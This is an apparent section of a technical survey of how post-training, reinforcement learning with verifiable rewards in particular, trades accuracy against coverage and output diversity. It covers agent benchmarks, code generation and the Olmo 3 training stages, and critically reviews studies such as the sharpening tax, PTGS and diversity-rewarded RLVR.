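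That lead is weak evidence because it comes from 100 questions, of which the trained agent gained five and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is clearer. After training on expert demonstrations for the same 200 problems, the agent solved only 73% of the questions in 64 tries. It also averaged 14.7 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 before training and 45.5 after GRPO.

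### The sharpening tax

Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested the crossover on a much larger scale. They took 14 pairs of released models, each a base model and its post-trained version, from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. Post-training covers all the fine-tuning a company does before release, so it may include supervised and preference training as well as reinforcement learning. The models made 128 attempts at each task in three agent benchmarks: 200 multi-turn function-calling tasks from BFCL, 500 shopping tasks from WebShop and 770 tool-use tasks from ACEBench.

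The tax is based on how much a model gains from retrying. For a budget of K attempts, the raw gain A adds up the distance between pass@K and pass@k at every smaller budget:

A(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k), for k from 1 to K − 1

A equals the average number of failed attempts before the first success, with tasks that the model never solves within the budget counting as zero. A calibrated version divides by the number of terms and by the failure rate on the first try:

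S(K) = A(K) / [(K − 1) × (1 − pass@1)]

The sharpening tax is the base model's value minus the post-trained model's, for either A or S.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten tasks half the time. After post-training, it always solves four of them, never solves two, and still solves the other four half the time.

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 |
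| Post-trained model | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.775 |

The curves cross between one and two attempts. For K = 4, A is 0.438 + 0.188 + 0.063, or about 0.69, for the base model and 0.175 + 0.075 + 0.025, or 0.275, for the post-trained model. The raw tax is the difference, about 0.41. Dividing the base model's A by 3 × 0.5 gives 0.46, and dividing the post-trained model's by 3 × 0.4 gives 0.23. The calibrated tax is the difference between these, 0.23.

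Both the raw and the calibrated tax can be positive even when coverage has risen. If the post-trained model always solved all six changed tasks, it would be better at every budget, with a pass@4 of 0.975. The raw tax would still be 0.41, because fewer tasks would need a retry. The calibrated tax would be zero in this case.

### Forty-two comparisons

At 128 attempts, the calibrated tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark, but in 12 of those 36 the post-trained model solved more tasks than the base model. The base model had higher coverage in 26 of the 42 combinations. Oh and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals for the differences in coverage show the base model clearly ahead in 18 combinations and the post-trained model in 13.

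A larger tax also doesn't necessarily mean a greater loss of coverage. Post-training raised the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model's coverage on BFCL from 47% to 74%, and the tax was 0.075. It lowered the 31-billion-parameter model's coverage on WebShop from 88% to 56%, yet the tax was only 0.036, partly because that base model needed few retries for most of its successes. Developers who want to measure lost coverage should therefore compare pass@k directly.

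Larger base models overtook their post-trained versions in fewer attempts. On WebShop, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model had solved 49% of tasks after 128 attempts, compared with 65% for its post-trained version, while the 31-billion-parameter base model took the lead at about 3 attempts. On BFCL, the same large model took the lead at around 30 attempts. Averaged over all three benchmarks, the largest base model of each family took the lead at about 22 attempts, while the smallest models never did within the budget. Small base models often fail at basics that post-training teaches them, such as writing a valid tool call, so they have less coverage to lose.

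These crossovers depend on a harness, a layer of software that describes the tools to the base model and turns its text into tool calls. With the harness, the average pass@32 of eight base models on BFCL rose from 15% to 49%. On WebShop, the largest Gemma base model solved 78% of tasks in 32 attempts with the harness but 39% without it, which is below the 52% its post-trained version solved with the benchmark's own interface. The post-trained models did worse on average with the harness, so Oh and colleagues let each kind of model use the interface that suited it. This is a fair way to test what a base model can do, but the measured tax partly reflects the quality of the harness.

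Oh and colleagues also switched off thinking mode, in which a post-trained model reasons at length before it acts, because their budget counted attempts and thinking makes each attempt use more computation. In a check with two large models on BFCL, thinking mode improved the post-trained models, but the base models still caught up at large k and the tax did not become negative. They did not repeat this check on WebShop, where the largest coverage losses occurred.

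### Always solved or never solved

Coverage falls because post-training pushes tasks towards being either always solved or never solved. Before post-training, the largest Gemma model solved 87.6% of WebShop tasks in some but not all of its 128 attempts. Afterwards, that share was 30.0%. The share it always solved rose from zero to 26.0%, and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, where RLVR increased both the number of problems with accuracy near 1 and the number with accuracy 0.

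"Never solved" means only that all 128 attempts failed, which would happen about 28% of the time for a task with a true success rate of 1%.

A theorem by Oh and colleagues relates the raw tax to the fraction of tasks whose outcomes post-training makes certain. Suppose that post-training turns a fraction λ of tasks into certain successes or certain failures, regardless of how hard they were, and leaves the rest alone. Retries don't help on a task that a model always or never solves, so that task adds nothing to A. The post-trained model therefore keeps 1 − λ of the base model's A, and the raw tax is λ times the base model's A. In the ten-task example, λ is 0.6 and the base model's A is 0.69, so the raw tax is 0.41.

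The calibrated score depends on which extreme the tasks reach. If λ₀ is the fraction that become certain failures and ε is the base model's failure rate on the first try, the post-trained model keeps this share of S:

(1 − λ)ε / [(1 − λ)ε + λ₀]

In the example, the share is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or one half. If there are no new certain failures, the share is 1 and the calibrated tax is zero.

The published WebShop results allow a rough test of the theorem. If tasks moved all the way to the extremes, the middle group and A should have shrunk by the same fraction.

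| Largest model of each family | Middle group before and after (%) | Share of middle group lost | Share of A lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.6, 30.0 | 66% | about 58% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.8, 50.0 | 40% | about 49% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 84.4, 71.4 | 15% | about 44% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 78.8, 72.2 | 8% | about 55% |

The match is reasonable for Gemma and Qwen2.5 and poor for the other two. Many of their tasks probably moved towards an extreme without reaching it. For example, a task that a model solves 95% of the time still belongs to the middle group, but retries add little to it. Oh and colleagues present total collapse as a limiting case, and on these numbers it seems to describe only some model families. Even where it holds, the theorem can explain the tax only after the fact, because a developer can't measure λ until after post-training.

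### A forecast from eight attempts

Oh and colleagues do offer another kind of forecast. They estimated the calibrated tax for 8 attempts on half of the tasks and compared it with the tax for 32 attempts on the other half. Across the 42 combinations, the rank correlation was 0.85, so combinations with a relatively high tax at 8 attempts usually had a relatively high tax at 32.

A rank correlation compares only the order of two sets of numbers. Suppose three models have taxes of −0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 at 8 attempts, and 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30 at 32. The rank correlation is 1, although the first tax has changed sign and the last has grown sixfold. In the real data, the smallest models often had a negative tax at up to 8 attempts and a positive one with more attempts. A developer could use the forecast to decide which of several models to test more fully. To predict the tax itself, the developer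 would also need a fitted formula and its typical error.

The forecast also extrapolates only to more attempts by the same model. A developer in the middle of a training run can't use it to predict how much coverage the next hundred steps will remove. Testing such a prediction would require early and late checkpoints from many runs, but each of the 42 combinations uses a finished model.

Even after training, a small pilot can improve coverage. Oh and colleagues used 32 pilot attempts per task to choose between the base and post-trained models. Average coverage exceeded the post-trained model's in five of six groups of results, by up to 13.6 points. This method requires a way to check whether an attempt succeeded.

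### A temperature for each task

Oh and colleagues also developed a reinforcement learning method meant to preserve coverage, called posterior-tempered group sampling (PTGS). Standard training samples every attempt at the same temperature, while PTGS estimates the model's current success rate on each task and samples harder tasks at a higher temperature. They tested it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two puzzles: Sokoban, where the agent pushes a box onto a target, and FrozenLake, where it crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole.

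With typical settings, a task that the model always fails gets a temperature near 1.5, one that it solves half the time gets 1, and one that it always solves gets 0.67. The higher temperature is meant to produce occasional successes on hard tasks, so that training has something to reinforce. In a group of 16 attempts, a task with a 2% success rate yields at least one success 28% of the time. If a higher temperature raised the success rate to 5%, the chance of at least one success would be 56%. For most of training in these runs, PTGS reduced the share of groups with no success, although a higher temperature could also lower the success rate on a hard task.

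The table gives averages over five runs, tested on 64 new tasks. The last column is again the coverage lost since the start divided by the accuracy gained.

| Puzzle and method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) | Coverage points lost per accuracy point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, starting model | 20.7 | 76.6 | – |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 0.84 |
| PPO with PTGS | 61.1 | 69.7 | 0.17 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 1.35 |
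| GRPO with PTGS | 39.1 | 72.5 | 0.22 |
| FrozenLake, starting model | 26.3 | 89.1 | – |
| PPO | 63.7 | 74.1 | 0.40 |
| PPO with PTGS | 65.0 | 80.0 | 0.24 |
| GRPO | 63.4 | 77.8 | 0.30 |
| GRPO with PTGS | 67.3 | 81.2 | 0.19 |

PTGS raised both accuracy and coverage in all four comparisons. The individual gains are uncertain, because the 95% intervals for PPO with and without PTGS overlap on both measures and both puzzles. For GRPO, Oh and colleagues also chose the PTGS settings by their peak validation scores, which favours the method somewhat. Part of the gain on Sokoban may come from a higher sampling temperature, since a fixed temperature of 1.5 also raised accuracy there to 57.4% and coverage to 64.4%, although it lowered both on FrozenLake.

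Song and colleagues found a similar improvement in maths when they trained models with a penalty for answers that other samples in the same group had already given. These models generally did better than plain GRPO at both small and large k. On unsolved questions, eight samples contained 5.4 distinct answers on average, compared with 4.8 under GRPO, while the number on solved questions hardly changed.

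These experiments rule out a fixed ratio between accuracy gained and coverage lost. On Sokoban, the coverage lost per point of accuracy varied eightfold with the training method, even though the starting model, tasks and reward stayed the same. A curve fitted to ordinary PPO runs would have excluded the combination of accuracy and coverage that PTGS reached. Even so, coverage averaged across runs was always lower than the starting model's, with or without PTGS.

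## Correctness against variety in generated programs

Coverage doesn't measure how many different ways a model can solve the same problem. Code is well suited to studying this because a computer can check a program by running it. A program also contains its whole solution, so researchers can compare two correct answers directly. But deciding what counts as a different program is difficult.

### Four ways to compare programs

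Suppose the task is to find the largest even number in a list. A model might write these two programs:

```python
def largest_even(nums):
    evens = [n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0]
    return max(evens)
```

```python
def find_top(values):
    candidates = [v for v in values if v % 2 == 0]
    return max(candidates)
```

Apart from the built-in function `max`, no name appears in both, yet the method is the same: collect the even numbers and take the largest. A third program could sort the list in descending order and return the first even number. That is a different method with the same result. Researchers compare such programs at four levels:

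- **Text.** The simplest metrics count the words and symbols that two programs share. By this standard the first two programs differ a good deal.
- **Syntax tree.** This is the nested structure of statements and expressions in a program. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, replace all names with standard ones and count the distinct subtrees. The first two programs have identical trees.
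- **Algorithm.** Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, use a language model to label each program's general approach, techniques and data structures. The sorting program would probably get a different label from the other two.
- **Behaviour.** Shypula and colleagues treat two programs as equivalent if they give the same outputs on every test input. All three programs are equivalent on any list that contains an even number.

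Correct answers to an ordinary programming task must all give the same outputs, so their behaviour can't be used to measure variety among them. Shypula and colleagues therefore wrote 108 open-ended tasks that specify the form of the input but not what the program should compute.

The metrics can even disagree about which of two pairs of programs is more alike. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) uses JPlag, a plagiarism detector that matches runs of code structure and largely ignores names and layout. One pair of programs that differed mainly in variable names had a JPlag similarity of 1.00 and a word overlap of 0.45. Another pair, in which one program used a loop and the other a list comprehension, had a JPlag similarity of 0.68 and a word overlap of 0.56.

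The choice of metric can also reverse a conclusion about training. When Shypula and colleagues sampled 32 programs per task, models tuned with reinforcement learning had less varied text and syntax than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but scored higher on behavioural diversity because more of their programs ran. Among working programs alone, the models tuned with reinforcement learning repeated the same behaviour more often. The behavioural score also counts a working program and a broken one as different, so 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 out of 1. Part of the gain may therefore come from producing more working programs rather than more varied ones.

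### Evidence for a tradeoff

*Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?* (2024) reports that programs from instruction-tuned models were on average 26% more similar to one another than programs from their base models. The tuned models used the same function and variable names more consistently, so some of the added similarity is probably stylistic.

Le Bronnec and colleagues measured the effect of RLVR more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks for beginners, and on two sets of competition problems, Code-Contest and TACO. They then sampled 200 programs per test problem and defined JPlag diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between two programs in a pair.

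When the reward was correctness alone, diversity fell in 57% of 2,745 before-and-after comparisons and rose in 36%. Diversity fell by 0.046 on average, while pass@1 rose by 9.5 points. The tradeoff was therefore mild and unreliable. Pass@100 also rose, by 10.6 points, so the lost variety did not reduce average coverage within 100 attempts.

Models also produce much less variety than people do. Jangra and Muresan sampled 50 programs per problem from 24 models and calculated a Vendi score using an embedding model they trained to recognise different algorithms. The most varied model scored 4.84, while the human solutions scored 14.27. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemma 4 31B for a solution unlike its earlier ones, it reached 70.5% of the human score on problems with at least 25 correct solutions from both the model and people. The model can therefore produce much of the missing variety,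 but it rarely does so in ordinary sampling. The study doesn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from fine-tuning.

### A reward for not repeating

Le Bronnec and colleagues then changed the reward to discourage repetition. For each group of programs, they added a multiple of the group's JPlag diversity to the reward for correctness. Each program's credit for diversity is how much the group's diversity would fall without it.

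For example, suppose a group contains three copies of one program and a fourth program whose similarity to each copy is 0.2. The average similarity over the six pairs is 0.6, so the diversity is 0.4. Without the fourth program, the diversity would be 0, so the fourth program earns 0.4. Without one of the copies, the diversity would be 0.53, so each copy loses 0.13.

In the table, the first number in each cell comes from correctness-only RLVR and the second from training with the diversity term.

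| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@10 (%) | Pass@100 (%) | JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 79.1, 90.0 | 88.0, 98.5 | 90.8, 99.2 | 0.305, 0.927 |
| Qwen3-8B, TACO | 29.2, 30.3 | 48.2, 55.5 | 58.5, 68.7 | 0.337, 0.696 |
| Qwen3-8B, Code-Contest | 17.4, 20.3 | 33.5, 35.8 | 45.6, 47.7 | 0.370, 0.466 |
| Olmo 3 7B, MBPP | 64.8, 71.6 | 84.1, 95.0 | 91.9, 98.2 | 0.555, 0.872 |
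| Olmo 3 7B, TACO | 26.3, 26.0 | 45.5, 46.5 | 58.0, 58.9 | 0.426, 0.549 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Code-Contest | 14.5, 14.3 | 29.0, 30.1 | 41.2, 41.2 | 0.465, 0.495 |

The baseline is another trained model rather than the model before training. The new reward gave both much higher accuracy and much higher diversity than this baseline on MBPP. The gains were smaller on the competition problems and almost disappeared for Olmo 3.

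JPlag diversity was part of the reward, so its rise from 0.305 to 0.927 mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. Metrics outside the reward rose too. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, diversity of wording rose from 0.143 to 0.598, and a Vendi score based on code embeddings rose from 1.24 to 2.71. JPlag diversity among correct programs alone rose from 0.275 to 0.921, so the overall increase did not come only from more varied incorrect programs.

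The model is less likely to have learned dozens of new methods. When the researchers grouped near-duplicates, the effective number of groups among correct programs rose from 17 to 81. Few beginners' tasks have 81 different algorithms, and the Vendi score corresponds to fewer than three effective kinds of program. Some groups match real methods. In a task that asked whether some numbers in a set add up to a target, programs in one group built up a set of reachable sums, those in another filled in a table, and those in a third searched recursively. But Le Bronnec and colleagues concede that programs with the same algorithm can have a low JPlag similarity, and a reward for low similarity would favour such programs.

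The gain in accuracy doesn't depend on how one interprets the diversity. Over five runs of Qwen3-4B on MBPP, pass@1 averaged 89.8% with the diversity term and 72.3% without it, although it varied more between runs with the term (a standard deviation of 7.5 points). In a shorter experiment, a reward for differences in wording alone raised pass@1 from 75.1% to 86.5%, while an entropy bonus left both accuracy and diversity almost unchanged. Performance collapsed when the researchers rewarded diversity and ignored correctness.

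One plausible reason for the higher accuracy is that the diversity term provides a learning signal even when every program in a group fails. That signal makes repeated failures less likely and unusual attempts more likely.

More diversity is not always useful, though. Another objective credits a program only if its group would have failed without it. Compared with correctness-only training, this objective raised JPlag diversity from 0.337 to 0.522 for Qwen3-8B on TACO, but lowered pass@1 from 29.2% to 15.8% and pass@100 from 58.5% to 54.1%.

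### Hardware code and the limit of ten attempts

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, found no tradeoff in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. They used GRPO to train two versions of K2-Think, neither previously trained on hardware code, and tested them on 156 problems with ten attempts each. Pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 71.8% in the first model and from 67.1% to 73.1% in the second. Pass@10 rose from 78.2% to 84.0% and from 82.7% to 85.3%, respectively, and pass@5 also rose.

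They also tracked variety by recording the order of control-flow keywords, such as "if" and "case", in each program. A group of 32 programs contained about 11 or 12 different orders throughout training. This measure is coarse and includes programs that fail.

Ten attempts are too few to rule out a later crossover, since crossovers in Yue and colleagues' experiments often took tens or hundreds of attempts. Suppose the model had a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 12 problems before training, and training reduced this to zero. Pass@10 would fall by only 1.4 points, which gains on other problems could easily hide, but pass@128 would fall by 7.1 points. The sampling temperature of 0.2 weakens the test further, because it makes rarer the unusual attempts that would reveal the additional problems a base model can solve.

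Some losses don't show in the averages. After training, one model failed all ten attempts at each of 13 problems that it had usually solved before. The other model, which had already gone through general reinforcement learning, had no such losses among the 107 problems that it had usually solved. Much of the first model's improvement came from making fewer syntax errors, which fell from 15.4% to 7.4% of attempts. Teaching a model such basics can raise accuracy and coverage together, as it did for the small agents in the sharpening-tax study.

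### Partial credit

The form of the reward also affects the tradeoff between correctness and variety. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a binary reward, which requires a program to pass every test, with a pass-rate reward equal to the share of tests passed. With GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward gave a higher pass@1 than the binary reward (40.9% against 40.6%) but a lower pass@16 (55.6% against 57.6%).

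A gain of 0.3 points is too small to rely on, and the two measures moved in opposite directions in only one of four settings. In the other three, the binary reward did better on both. The loss at 16 attempts is more consistent, at 1.7 to 2.3 points in all four settings.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to partly correct programs that are far from a full solution. One program passed 84% of the tests by brute force, although its method could never have passed them all. They examined 392 tasks where no program in the group was fully correct. In 57% of these, the pass-rate reward reinforced at least one program with an unsuitable method and penalised at least one that needed only a small repair.

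### Screening checkpoints before reinforcement learning

Cui and colleagues fitted their entropy formula to code as well as maths, but it relies on data collected during reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, try to forecast results before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often fine-tune a model on example solutions first, then start reinforcement learning from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, but Aphale and Liu argue that this checkpoint can be the worst one to start from.

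Five checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, fine-tuned for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs (passes through the data), each received the same 400 steps of GRPO. The whole experiment was repeated with three random seeds. The entropy measure is the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, averaged over 40 problems, so it can be computed without generating any programs.

The table shows averages over the seeds. The peak is the best result during training, measured with 20 attempts per problem. The last two columns come from a separate evaluation with 128 attempts.

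| Epochs | Entropy before (nats) | Pass@1 before (%) | Peak pass@10 (%) | Pass@10 before (%) | Pass@10 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1 | 80.6 | 66.3 | 59.7 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3 | 75.0 | 66.0 | 64.3 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3 | 60.8 | 67.5 | 56.6 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Across the 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, early pass@1 had a rank correlation of −0.75 with the later peak, so checkpoints with higher early scores tended to reach lower peaks. The correlation between entropy and the later peak was +0.69.

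Aphale and Liu explain this through GRPO's need for mixed results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all g attempts in a group get the same reward with probability

(1 − p)^g + p^g

A group of eight sampled programs has a more than one-half chance of providing no learning signal when the probability p that a single program passes is below 0.083. In one run from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint, pass@1 fell to 2% by step 200. At that rate, 85% of groups would provide no learning signal.

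The formula is correct for a single problem, but the researchers apply it to an average over problems. Suppose a model never solves half of its problems and solves the others 37.4% of the time. Its average is 18.7%, well above the threshold, yet 51% of its groups provide no signal. The explanation also doesn't account for the initial decline. Pass@1 in that run had fallen from 18.7% to 8.5% by step 50, before it crossed the threshold, and a missing signal should stop a model from learning rather than make it much worse.

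Aphale and Liu propose two checks. The first flags a checkpoint as risky if its entropy before reinforcement learning is below 0.18 nats. The second stops the run if the lowest entropy among five problems falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 saves 62.5% of the planned training.

In the run used to set the limits, the second check flagged the 2.9-epoch and 5.8-epoch checkpoints, whose entropy had fallen by 56% and 64%. It missed the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, which had the second-lowest peak but whose entropy had fallen by only 28%. Entropy at step 10 alone correlated more strongly with the peak (+0.82) than the fall in entropy between steps 10 and 150 did (−0.69), so waiting until step 150 may not be worthwhile.

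### How far the threshold carries

The main practical result is that starting from the 1.9-epoch checkpoint instead of the 5.8-epoch one raises pass@10 on the larger evaluation from 0.553 to 0.643, a gain of 0.090. Aphale and Liu write in their workshop slides that the diagnostic picks the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, but that checkpoint's entropy of 0.163 is below the threshold, so the diagnostic flags it as risky. On the averages in the table, only the 1.0-epoch checkpoint passes, and choosing it would gain 0.044. The other 0.046 comes from choosing the 1.9-epoch checkpoint after seeing the evaluation results.

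According to the slides, entropy is also a better predictor than pass@1, although its correlation is weaker in absolute terms (0.69 versus 0.75). The number of epochs would have predicted better than either, since the average peak fell every time fine-tuning continued. With only five fine-tuning depths, it is difficult to separate the effect of low entropy from that of too much fine-tuning.

The size of the inversion is uncertain. Between the 1.0-epoch and 5.8-epoch checkpoints, the gap is 32.5 points in peak pass@10 but only 4.4 points on the larger evaluation. After training, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint also scored higher on the larger evaluation than at its supposed peak, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. On the larger evaluation, reinforcement learning lowered pass@10 for every Qwen checkpoint, and the highest score overall, 70.0%, came from the 5.8-epoch checkpoint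 before reinforcement learning.

The second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, was not used to set the threshold, so its results are a separate test. All four of its checkpoints had an average entropy of at least 0.18, and all four improved slightly, as the screen would predict. However, the lowest average was 0.185, and the reported spread implies that at least one of the three seeds was below the threshold. Choosing the 1.9-epoch checkpoint over the 5.8-epoch one gained only 0.009, and the checkpoint with the highest entropy ended with the lowest pass@10, at 0.841.

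Deliberately raising entropy also failed. Aphale and Liu applied label smoothing, which spreads some probability over the whole vocabulary, to the 5.8-epoch checkpoint. Its entropy rose and its pass@1 reached 60%, but its peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning was only 21.4%, the lowest in the study. They argue, reasonably, that entropy helps only when it is spread over plausible continuations, but a single entropy value doesn't distinguish plausible continuations from implausible ones. The reward-signal formula doesn't predict this failure either, since at a success rate of 60% only about 2% of groups would have identical rewards.

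Aphale and Liu describe their cut-offs as specific to the Qwen checkpoints and expect only the ordering to carry over, with lower entropy leading to worse results. The DeepSeek runs don't support even that ordering. To set a threshold for a new model, a developer would have to run reinforcement learning from several checkpoints, and would then already know which one was best.

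## Where language models lose variety: the Olmo 3 training stages

Released language models usually go through several stages of fine-tuning, and a curve fitted to reinforcement learning covers only one of them. A single curve could describe the whole process if every stage traded diversity for reward at the same rate. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They measured diversity after each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open language models, and argue that the training data largely determine when a model loses variety.

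Earlier work mostly attributed the loss of variety to particular training methods. Kirk and colleagues (2023), for example, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes outputs less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Olmo 3 allows a finer comparison because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a version of the model from every training stage.

### Three lines from one base model

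The study covers 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three lines:

- **Think** (three checkpoints) writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** (three checkpoints) answers directly. It went through the same kinds of stage with different data.
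- **RL-Zero** (six checkpoints) skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The runs differ in their rewards, which cover maths, code, instruction-following or a general mix.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, maths, code, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. They removed the reasoning text before measuring, so the results cover only the final answers.

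Their main metric is embedding distance. They also report a Vendi score computed from the same embeddings, a count of distinct n-grams adjusted for length, and a logical score. For the logical score, a classifier judges whether sentences from two outputs imply or contradict each other. A score near 0 means the sentences imply each other, 1 means they are unrelated on balance, and a higher score means contradictions outweigh implications.

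### The loss at each stage

The table shows how much embedding distance each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct end with similar diversity but lose it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to where the training answers came from. They say the Think examples came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whose answers would already have been fairly uniform. The Instruct examples came from a broader set of sources, which left more variety for DPO to remove.

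Supervised fine-tuning for the Instruct model started from the Think model's supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and training on the Instruct data raised this to 62%. The −38 in the table's Instruct row therefore combines a loss of 62 points in the first round of supervised fine-tuning with a gain of 24 in the second.

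Some of that gain came with worse answers. On CNN/DailyMail, a news summarisation task, the embedding distance rose from 0.083 to 0.223, but the share of summaries that an AI judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 97% to 20%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 92% to 73%. For summaries of Reddit posts, the distance rose from 0.168 to 0.268, and the share the judge preferred to the references also rose, from 32% to 72%.

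The Instruct answers may have come from a less varied mix of models than the explanation by data sources implies. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources, but the developers, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), report in *Olmo 3* that they replaced completions from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The developers also added many examples of software tool use to the Instruct data and left out the reasoning text, and either change could have affected variety.

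The reinforcement learning stages also differed, although Karouzos and colleagues treat them as the same. Think trained on 104,869 prompts, while Instruct trained on 171,950, with easier maths and code problems and no advance filtering by difficulty. These differences could explain why the table shows variety rising in Think and falling in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest instead that Think had almost no variety left to lose, while Instruct still had some.

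### Quality gained at each stage

The results from Karouzos and colleagues can show whether a curve of reward against diversity is plausible, although they did not fit one. The table gives the quality and embedding distance of several checkpoints on two tasks. For stories, quality is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the checkpoint's story to the base model's.

| Checkpoint | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K distance | Story win rate (%) | Story distance |
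|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56 | 0.172 | – | 0.540 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 92 | 0.061 | 96.8 | 0.240 |
| Think, after DPO | 85 | 0.052 | 98.0 | 0.205 |
| Think, final | 93 | 0.051 | 97.3 | 0.199 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 73 | 0.105 | 93.1 | 0.276 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 77 | 0.141 | 96.9 | 0.225 |
| Instruct, final | 80 | 0.078 | 97.3 | 0.202 |
| RL-Zero, maths rewards | 61 | 0.154 | 49.9 | 0.543 |

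A single curve would fit the story results quite well. Checkpoints with higher win rates generally produce less varied stories, and the final Think and Instruct models are almost identical on both measures. But the points form two clusters, one near the base model and one with win rates above 93%, so there is little evidence about the shape of the curve between them.

On GSM8K, no single curve can predict accuracy from diversity, because a distance of about 0.05 corresponds to both 85% and 93% accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised Think's accuracy by 8 points and left its distance almost unchanged, but it raised Instruct's accuracy by only 3 points and cut its distance almost in half. DPO, the stage before, had made Instruct both more accurate and more varied.

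To predict the next tradeoff between reward and diversity, a developer would at least need to know the model's current training stage and what data it has already been trained on. A curve fitted only to reinforcement learning, such as Cui and colleagues' entropy formula, would also miss the largest loss of diversity in the Think line, which occurred during supervised fine-tuning, a stage that doesn't optimize a reward.

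### Why the direct runs kept so much

The RL-Zero runs gained little, so the 93% in their row doesn't show that reinforcement learning barely harms diversity. Their GSM8K accuracy was between 49.8% and 61.0%, compared with 56.0% for the base model, and their stories won 49% to 55% of comparisons. A tradeoff curve would predict little diversity loss for gains this small.

The run with instruction-following rewards clearly gained reward without losing diversity. Its strict accuracy on IFEval rose from 44.7% to 59.7%. On the same test, the embedding distance between its answers rose from 0.349 to 0.397, and the distance among correct answers alone also rose.

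The same run lost 45% of its diversity on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, and the judge preferred its answers to the base model's in only 33% of comparisons. A model can therefore lose diversity without giving better answers, particularly on tasks that the reward does not cover.

The largest gain was on HumanEval, a set of Python tasks, where a longer run with code rewards raised accuracy from 1.6% to 66.5%. The overall distance also rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. The base model solved 24% of the MBPP tasks, so its near-zero score on HumanEval probably reflects a problem with answer format, which training could fix without narrowing the model's methods. But the distance among correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

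### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes looks less varied even if it still uses all its correct methods, as in the three-answer example of the first section. To separate removed errors from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance over all 16 outputs and again over only the correct ones. They count the fall in distance among correct outputs as real narrowing and express it as a share of the fall among all outputs.

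For example, suppose a base model answers a maths question wrongly half the time. When it is right, it uses algebra half the time and trial and error the other half. Two right answers are 0.4 apart if their methods differ and 0 apart if they match, and a wrong answer is 0.6 from any other answer. Two right answers picked at random are then 0.2 apart on average. Two answers picked at random from all its answers are both right a quarter of the time, so they are 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.5, apart on average.

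If fine-tuning removes the wrong answers and keeps the balance of methods, the overall distance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 but the distance among right answers stays at 0.2, so the whole loss comes from removing errors. If the model also switches entirely to algebra, both distances fall to 0. Real narrowing then accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 lost, or 40%.

In the study, real narrowing accounted for 83% of the diversity lost on IFEval, 57% to 64% in maths, 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. Whether a loss of diversity is mostly harmful can therefore depend on the task, and a curve of reward against total diversity would not show the difference.

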